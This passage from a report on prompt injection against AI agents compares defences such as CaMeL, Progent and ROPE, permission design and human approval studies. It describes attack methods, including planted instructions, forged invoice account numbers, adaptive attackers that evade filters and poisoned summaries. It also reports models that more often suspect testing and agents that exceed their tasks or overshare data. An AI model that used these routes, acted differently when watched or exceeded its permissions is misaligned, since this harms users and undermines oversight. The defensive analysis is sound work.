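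OpenAI and Google do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that it is not a problem a company can solve once and move on from. Google says that no detector catches every attempt, so it adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which links Gemini can open.

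These statements are compatible with the low success rates. Email providers block most spam but have not solved the problem, and senders keep changing their messages to get through. A spam message that gets through wastes only a few seconds, but a planted instruction may lead an agent to send a firm's contracts to an outsider.

Test results for the newest models are also harder to interpret, because these models more often suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a similar OpenAI finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, and his review of Argon reports the same trend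 at Google.

None of these findings shows that the models resist injections better in tests than in ordinary use. But a model could learn to recognise an artificial scenario with an obvious attack in it and behave more carefully there, which would inflate its score. Developers could check this by comparing test results with attacks on agents in ordinary use, although such attacks are rare and hard to detect.

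Resistance can also decline from one version to the next. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra refuses after observing a decline in resistance to jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but training has to address both, and Anthropic's results show that fixing one can affect the other. A company that has tested its agent therefore cannot assume that the result still holds after the provider updates the model.

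An office assistant running on a current model would very probably ignore a crude line in an invoice telling it to forward the firm's correspondence. It would do less well against an attacker who had practised on the same assistant. These benchmarks test only planted instructions, so their scores don't show whether it would catch a false account number in an invoice.

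## Can a system keep untrusted data from directing actions?

Even the most resistant models follow some planted instructions, and training them to spot instructions does little to protect them from forged facts. Developers can instead put ordinary software around the model to control which data may influence which action. Hostile text may still fool the model, but it can't change the software's fixed rules. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a similar way.

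### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes material between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as $VAR2, and the privileged model has the controller display $VAR2. The privileged model handles only the names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches a model that could act on it.

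Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model defeats it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper, pointed out another flaw that he had missed, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different address, and the privileged model then sends the document there. The attacker changes one value without changing the plan, as the thief did with the invoice.

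### CaMeL, step by step

The same paper introduced a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models but also tracks where each value came from. In the invoice example, it would work like this:

1. The planning model reads only the office manager's request to pay whatever falls due this week. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the invoices, extracts the details and pays those that are due.
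2. An interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the mail tool.
3. When the program needs a value from an invoice, the interpreter passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which returns the value in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. An account number extracted from an outsider's attachment is as untrusted as the attachment.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It then allows the payment, blocks it or asks the manager.

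A planted instruction to forward the firm's correspondence fails because no line of the program forwards mail and the model that reads the instruction has no tools. The altered account number does reach the fifth step. There, CaMeL pays the thief if the policy accepts account numbers from invoices, but stops the payment or asks the user about it if the policy accepts only those in the firm's supplier ledger.

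A better program would take only the supplier's name and the amount from the invoice and look up the account number in the ledger, so the thief's account number would never enter the payment. But the amount would still come from an outsider, and a policy that rejected such amounts would stop the firm from paying its bills.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

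CaMeL's threat model excludes text that only misleads the reader, such as a slanted summary. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels that can leak private data without passing it directly into a tool call. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who notices the error learns that the value meets that condition.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

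CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can sit between an existing agent and its tools and check every call. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call based on its arguments, for instance allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Any call that no rule allows is blocked.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because hostile text could influence those proposals, a solver (a program that settles logical questions by fixed methods) compares each one with the current rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

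A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy can take effect without approval only if it allows nothing that the old one blocked, so the agent's permissions cannot grow unnoticed.

In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they had set it to approve every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

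But the guarantee doesn't cover the altered invoice. If the request names no payee, the first policy may allow payments without naming one. The model then reads the invoice and proposes to allow payments only to the account listed on it. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change without asking, and the thief's account becomes the only one the assistant can pay. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

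### ROPE: rules on where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks where each sensitive value, such as a payee, came from, but lets the agent change its plan as it works. It can accept a value from three kinds of source: the user's request and identity, an authenticated source that the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records.

Before any task, the operator lists every parameter that could do harm and gives each a default rule. For each task, a model called the router reads the request, but no outside content, and adjusts the rules where necessary. A fixed program then labels everything the agent reads by origin. If Cₜ is the set of texts that a parameter's rule accepts by step t, ROPE allows a value v only if

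v occurs whole in some text c ∈ Cₜ

Ma and colleagues prove two properties for parameters with such a rule. A value that appears only in text outsiders can write is always blocked, and rewording the hostile text cannot change the decision on a given value. Both proofs assume that origin labels are correct, and the first also assumes clean records and a complete list of harmful parameters. Neither proof covers parameters that may hold any text, such as the body of a message.

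This strictness can also block legitimate payments. In one task, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. There was no attack, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, just as it would have blocked one to a thief's account. In the invoice example, ROPE would allow a payment to a supplier whose details were in the firm's payment records, but not to a new supplier whose details appeared only in an invoice.

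| | CaMeL | Progent | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The source of each value, within a plan based on the request | The tool and its arguments | Whether each sensitive value appears in an accepted source |
| What it guarantees | Outside text cannot add steps to the plan or get a value past the policy | Permissions cannot grow without approval | Values found only in text outsiders can write cannot fill protected parameters |
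| What it assumes | An honest request, correct tags and a sound policy | An honest request and careful approval | An honest request, truthful labels, clean records and a complete list of parameters |
| A thief's account number in an invoice | Depends on the policy | May get through | Blocked if the payee has an origin rule |

The three systems differ most in how much useful work they allow. Ma and colleagues compared them on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks in which agents often have to change their plans. Without a defence, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7%, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 6.7% of the tasks with Progent and none with CaMeL.

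CaMeL's score of zero is unsurprising, since its planner has to write the program before reading any data. CaMeL also needs detailed policies for each setting, so poorly fitting policies may explain part of the result. Its 77% on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks where an email determines the next step.

ROPE's lead comes partly from its router, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agent it protected. With three cheaper routers, the agent completed only 20.0 to 23.3% of the tasks, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding these routers to loosen the default rules stopped every attack but reduced task completion to 15.0–18.3%. That is no better than the 18.3% achieved with DRIFT, an older defence that checks the agent's actions against an expected plan.

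Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found a similar trade-off. None combined strong protection, usefulness and speed. Agents with defences that control their actions cost up to three times as much to run as undefended agents.

### Results against adaptive attacks

Developers had tested most of these systems against fixed collections of attacks. Two evaluations from June 2026 used adaptive attacks instead.

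*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that revised each planted text six times and learned only whether it had worked. On a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the PIGuard filter, standard attacks never succeeded, but the automated attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model's judgement, it raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. It succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

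The attack's success also depended heavily on how much the user's request left open. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The rate was 63.9% when the user named the action but left details open, and 43.3% when the request specified everything. The first group contained only 24 cases, but the three groups ranked in the same order with another model. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% in every group. With the most open requests, Progent and DRIFT often did this by restricting the agent to reading, which protects the user but prevents the agent from completing the tasks.

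Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops security tools for agents, tested Progent on a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Over three runs, the standard attack succeeded an average of 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under the standard attack with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and Progent required about 15 times as many model calls.

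*AutoDojo* cautions that its attack may have been weak, because disguising the text from Progent also made the agent less likely to follow it. The *ROPE* paper, which shares four authors with *AutoDojo*, reports success rates above 12% against Progent on AgentDyn with two models. The available results suggest that fixed rules are harder to defeat than filters, but a determined human attacker might do better than any of the attacks tested.

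### How a summary can change permissions

Systems that derive permissions from the user's request must distinguish the user's words from other text, which becomes difficult once a model has summarized a long conversation. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex. The products inserted every summary as a user message, and Progent, one such permission system, looks for the user's request in those messages.

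In one test, a user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from an attacker, contained a different account number as plain data. After a model had summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account in 91% of 320 cases. When GPT-5.5 wrote it, the figure was 59%. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed these payments. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini under the summary-based policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

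Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write a new policy for each request, whereas its own integrations write one per session. A fixed policy avoids the problem, but the agent completed only 12% of second tasks with one, compared with 68% when each request got a new policy.

In a separate test, two recent models flagged the planted instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries they wrote that kept the attacker's details. They rarely flagged an account number written as ordinary data.

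Fei and colleagues prove that better models cannot fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system that sees only text accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_F the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

p_L − p_F ≤ d

where d measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If d is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine changes of bank details, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. A perfect imitation makes d zero, and the system then accepts forgeries as often as genuine records.

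Their solution is to give the agent the summary and give the permission system's policy model only the user's messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and preserves word for word. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the system permits nothing. No attack succeeded in the 40 attacked sessions where the agent read the summary. The agent completed 13 or 19 of the 40 tasks, depending on where the harness placed the summary, compared with 27 without a summary.

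CaMeL was less exposed because it attaches authority to individual values; attacks succeeded in 3 of 36 banking cases after summarising. OpenAI has also changed Codex's safety reviewer, which has attributed summaries to the assistant since 15 October 2026. When the researchers rewrote a saved summary to include a request the user never made, the older version of the reviewer approved the attacker's action in 5 of 33 cases and the newer version in none.

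### Can these systems stop a false fact?

Origin checks can keep untrusted data from directing an action when a trusted source, such as the supplier ledger, has the right value and the policy requires the agent to use it. If the invoice is the only source, an origin check has to either accept both genuine and forged numbers or reject both.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that allowed payments only to known payees. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% with both models tested, because the system blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test covered only 20 combinations of task and attack, and neither model fell for the attack even without the system.

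A payment can also go to the wrong known payee. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. On the banking tasks, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks, but planted text still diverted some payments to other payees the user knew. In the office example, a thief who is already a supplier could divert a payment in the same way.

Authentication does not establish that a statement is true, either. If a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends new bank details from it, the message will pass authentication, and a rule that accepts account numbers from that sender will accept the thief's account number.

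Some attacks cause harm without using a sensitive parameter. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 standard attacks that succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In the remaining 7, the user had let text that the attacker could write fully determine a sensitive value.

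### If the planning model has a backdoor

A planner with a backdoor could write a harmful program without reading any hostile text. If the planner never reads outside content, a web page can't trigger the backdoor, but the user might still trigger it by typing something ordinary, such as the company name in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

The remaining protection is the check on each action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such a check, assuming the model was already fully compromised. It inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one in 609 combinations of task and attack, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted. It traced 4 of the failures (22%) to an incomplete policy. The test is useful evidence about a model that requests a harmful action, but a backdoored model might also write the plan or the rules.

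The effect of a backdoored model would depend on the system's design. In CaMeL, a backdoored planner could write the thief's account number into its program. If the interpreter treated everything in the program as coming from the user, the number would pass as trusted. ROPE would compare the number with the text of the request and block it. But ROPE's router is also a language model, and a backdoored router could set the thief's account as the permitted payee unless the operator prevents the router from loosening the defaults. In Progent, a backdoored policy model could write lax rules from the start, and only fixed rules set by people would still hold. These conclusions are inferred from the designs, not from experiments.

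### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's developers say a major limitation is that users have to write its security rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is very nervous about anything that requires end users to think about security policies. The person who knows that a supplier has changed banks usually works in accounts and may not know how to write that as a rule.

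Progent and ROPE shift much of this work to language models. ROPE's developers had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the default rules for each benchmark, then reviewed them by hand. Such a review needs to be thorough, because the guarantee does not cover a harmful parameter that the rules leave out. Even a complete set of rules can permit something the people who wrote it would not have wanted. In one *NOMOS* test, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid it.

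Someone also has to decide which sources to trust, and Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed specified this poorly. FIDES, another system that tracks the origin of data, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. All of these designs trust whatever the user types. If the office manager copies the thief's account number from an email into the request, the software treats it as the manager's own instruction.

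## Which permissions should an agent hold, and who should approve its actions?

An agent should hold only the permissions its current task needs, and a person should approve the few risky actions that fixed rules cannot settle. But narrow permissions take work to set up and make an agent less useful, and people often approve requests without checking them. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command.

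### Redesigning the invoice assistant

The office assistant can read the whole mailbox, open any website, write to anyone and pay any account. It holds these permissions all the time, although it pays invoices only once a week. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, advises companies to assume that an attacker will eventually control the model, and to limit the damage with ordinary security tools outside it.

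The payment tool is the most important thing to change, because the model currently fills in the account number itself. McKerchar recommends "sealed" tools for the most sensitive connections. The agent chooses the tool and supplies a few values in a fixed format, while a separate program holds the password and contacts the service. The firm's payment tool could accept only the name of a supplier in the ledger, an amount and an invoice number, then look up the account number itself. The model might still treat the thief's account number as genuine, but it could not enter that number into the payment tool.

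The table lists this change and seven others. The dollar amounts are only examples.

| Choice | In the invoice assistant | What it stops | What it costs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed payment tool | The tool takes account numbers from the ledger | Payment to an account number planted in an invoice | An employee has to add new suppliers and confirm changes of bank |
| Access per task | The assistant sees a folder of current invoices, not the mailbox | Theft of old correspondence | It cannot find the email in which a supplier agreed to a discount |
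| Short-lived credentials | Its access to the payment tool expires an hour after each payment run starts | Use of stolen access days later | Another system has to issue new access for every run |
| Read-only mode | It can read the ledger but not change it | False bank details entering the ledger through the assistant | An employee makes all the updates |
| Isolated execution | It opens attachments in a disposable container | Malicious code reaching the firm's other files | Someone has to configure each new program it needs |
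| Restricted outgoing connections | It can contact only the payment service and known suppliers | Uploads of files to a stranger's website | It cannot do web research, and the list needs upkeep |
| Spending limits | It can pay up to $1,000 per invoice and $5,000 a week | Larger losses | Bigger bills wait for a person |
| Reversible actions | It schedules payments for the next working day | Fraud that somebody notices in time to cancel | Payments take longer |

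These choices leave gaps. McKerchar warns that isolation does not prevent an agent from misusing the tools and passwords it needs for its job. Access that expires after an hour won't stop an attack that takes a minute. The sealed tool blocks the altered account number, but it would still pay an inflated bill from a genuine supplier.

Spending limits contain some of what gets through. A limit per invoice does little by itself, because a dishonest supplier can send several small bills. If the payment service enforces a weekly limit *T*, and the firm takes *w* weeks to notice false payments, the most it can lose is

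T × w

With a limit of $5,000 a week, the firm could lose about $20,000 if it checks its payments against suppliers' statements once a month, but only $5,000 if it checks every week.

Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated execution as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. McKerchar adds that every sealed tool needs its own definition, and that some pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be effective. A system could also grant permissions for one task and then withdraw them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists this as an open research problem in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), partly because people value agents for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day.

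Dividing the work between agents can recover some of the lost usefulness. Comparing paper prices online does not require the firm's mailbox or bank account, so a separate research agent could do it and report to the office manager. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode for such tasks, which gives the agent no access to the user's credentials. Protective modes can also have flaws. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI had to patch ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outside connections, after researchers found a way around it.

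### The Rule of Two

A firm also needs to decide when narrow permissions are enough and when a person has to supervise. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. It builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

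- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

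Each of Meta's examples removes or restricts one property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it asks for approval before booking anything. A research assistant can send requests to any website, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A company's internal coding agent can change live systems, so the company filters the agent's inputs by author.

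An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might search the web first and gain access to internal data later, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate outside. The web text is still in its context, so being able to both read internal data and communicate outside would give it all three properties.

The original invoice assistant has all three properties. The firm cannot remove A, because suppliers write the invoices, or B, because the payment service is a sensitive system. It can only restrict C. In one of Meta's examples, an email agent satisfies the rule if it can write only to trusted recipients. By analogy, an assistant that can pay only suppliers in the ledger might satisfy it without approval for each payment. But it could still overpay those suppliers, so the firm has to judge how tightly it must restrict C before it can treat C as absent.

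Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with the ability to read untrusted text and change things may do harm even without access to private data, and that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

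Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't affect its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

The reply deals with the most obvious counterexample, an agent that pays strangers' bills without reading any private data. This agent seems to have only A and C, but its access to the payment service also gives it B. But the rule then depends on correctly identifying every sensitive system, and a firm may not think of a shared to-do list as sensitive until an agent starts taking payment instructions from it.

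Willison's objection still applies to harm outside the user's systems. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms on any website, so an attacker could use it to post spam or false reviews without affecting anything its user cares about. Because the rule covers one session at a time, an agent with only A and C could also write a false note that another agent, with B and C, later reads as internal data.

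The Rule of Two works better as a minimum than as proof of safety. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes. Before he added the objection to his post, Willison saw a strong case for the rule as the best practical advice then available. For agents with all three properties, the rule usually falls back on human approval, which Meta admits can fail if the user confirms blindly.

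### Do people check what they approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the study mentioned at the start of this section. Testers approved or refused the agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

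The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition made people less careful, but about 83% approved the command even early in a session.

In this study, adding human review to auto mode, the automated reviewer, would have blocked few additional commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

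Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and developers may be more careful with real projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they think harder when a request looks like a real decision.

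In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of working faster. These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

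People who do not work in software may find the decisions even harder. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 such people supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, although no attacker was steering the agent. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven, and averaged about eight seconds per decision.

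Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Comparing this rate with that of the group that decided on everything is slightly unfair, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the requests their rules blocked. But even counting those requests, 60% of the seven actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the other.

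Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Some participants may also have read the requests and wanted the extras, such as $12 of travel insurance. The study therefore measures how often people let an agent exceed its task, which doesn't always mean they failed to check its requests.

An approval prompt can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

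### Can an automated reviewer replace the person?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test Claude's auto mode in 72 scenarios containing planted instructions, each run 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex was 5.83%.

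However, even with auto mode off, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer added. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model. Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026, wrote that he would "love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users.

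After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, its miss rate in a separate test with synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode may be better than a distracted user, but it would be a poor final check on large payments. Like the second-model check tested in AgentDojo, it may also miss forged facts, such as a false account number.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in one study missed most dangerous commands. Examining one important change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day, but none of these studies measured how well people do when they receive only a few requests, all of them important.

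### Permissions that last longer than the decision

A single approval can also cover more than the user realises. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how the YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse, Meta's personal agent, to help him sell items on Facebook Marketplace. Muse prepared a message that included his home address for pickup. Robb expected it to check with him before sharing the address, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". The agent sent the message to everyone who had made an offer.

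The permission system worked as designed, and nobody had attacked the agent. But an attacker may not need to plant an instruction or forge a fact. While that permission was in force, a stranger could get Robb's address just by making an offer.

Another user, the columnist Jason Aten, found that Muse's Mac app could read his text messages, although he believed he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that users have to turn on message syncing themselves. It isn't clear what Aten clicked, but he hadn't known that the agent had access.

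OpenAI's Dots let users sort actions more finely, with custom rules for what a Dot may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. An automatic review checks actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and the user always handles some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password. These rules add to the limits already described, which hide saved passwords from the model and make background research read-only.

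In December, OpenAI said that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026). Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they also make it more important that the agent interprets the earlier permission correctly, since a user and an agent can interpret the same "yes" very differently, as Robb and his agent did.

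Users also need a way to correct what an agent has learned. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a new view shows what a Dot is doing and lets the user stop a task. Users can also ask a Dot not to use certain information, but they cannot delete individual memories without deleting the whole Dot. Someone who discovers a false account number in its memory would therefore lose everything else the Dot has learned by removing it.

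### A better approval request

The redesigned invoice assistant could ask for approval only when a payment falls outside the fixed rules because the supplier is new, the bill exceeds the spending limit, or the amount differs from the order. McKerchar likewise recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and leaving the rare, irreversible ones to people.

The payment service should write the approval request from the firm's own records. If the assistant writes it, a forged fact that misled the assistant can also make the request look routine to the office manager. The request could show the supplier's usual bill beside the new one and highlight that the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the ledger, so the manager doesn't have to look for the discrepancy.

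A standing permission should be narrow too. "Always pay the paper supplier up to $300 a month until June" is much safer than "always allow payments". Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving just because they are tired of the prompts.

For the riskiest actions, McKerchar suggests a confirmation that the agent cannot imitate, such as a fingerprint on a separate device that approves a single transaction. This adds seconds or minutes to each approval, and somebody has to be available to give it. The fingerprint also proves only that the manager approved the payment, not that they checked the account number.

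### Who has to set the limits?

In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among agent developers, deploying organisations, tool makers and users. Developers should defend their models against injection and memory poisoning. Deploying organisations should isolate agents, restrict their access and keep logs. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant, and the potential damage grows with those permissions.

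This division makes sense for a firm with its own security staff. The developer can build a sealed payment tool, the firm can connect it to the ledger, and the office manager can decide which bills to pay. It works less well for Muse or a Dot, because a consumer has no security department. The developer also has to do the deploying organisation's job, mainly by choosing safe defaults. The Forum's members sell agents, so they have an interest in a framework that shares responsibility with their customers.

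Defaults matter because many people never change them. McKerchar notes that most agent products include some form of isolation, but that users often have to turn it on. Willison, writing about OpenAI's browser agent in 2025, said that leaving security decisions to users puts an unfair burden on almost all of them. The approval studies largely support him. Users can say what a task is for, but the system should not depend on them to stop a payment that it had enough information to block.

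Official guidance is less specific. The Frontier Model Forum considers the general frameworks of NIST, the US standards institute, still relevant for securing the computers and networks that agents use, but warns that agents create problems that existing frameworks were not designed for. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to limit what a model can do (David C, December 2025). In September 2026, two members of the US Congress announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for tracking, monitoring and controlling agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

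Two other US drafts would make companies liable for harm. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would allow claims against developers for financial and other harm. It would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

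| Document | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|
| Meta's Rule of Two and the Frontier Model Forum brief | No, both are voluntary advice |
| NIST's general frameworks | Some bind US federal agencies; private companies can usually choose, unless a contract or regulator requires them |
| The UK cyber security centre's advice | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No, its sponsors had announced it but not introduced it by mid-September 2026 |
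| SAFE AI Act | No, it was a discussion draft in December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start |
| Trump America AI Act | No, it was a discussion draft in March 2026 |

General laws on contracts, negligence and data protection still apply to companies that build or use agents. The new drafts would mainly change who pays when an agent causes harm, which could encourage developers to choose safer defaults.

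The invoice fraud shows why the wording of a liability law matters. The firm that loses the money is the assistant's user, so it may not count as a third party under the SAFE AI Act. A stranger whose data the assistant leaked would have a clearer claim. Blackburn's draft covers financial harm, but a court might still have to decide whether the developer's defective product or the firm's decision to let the assistant pay any account caused the loss.
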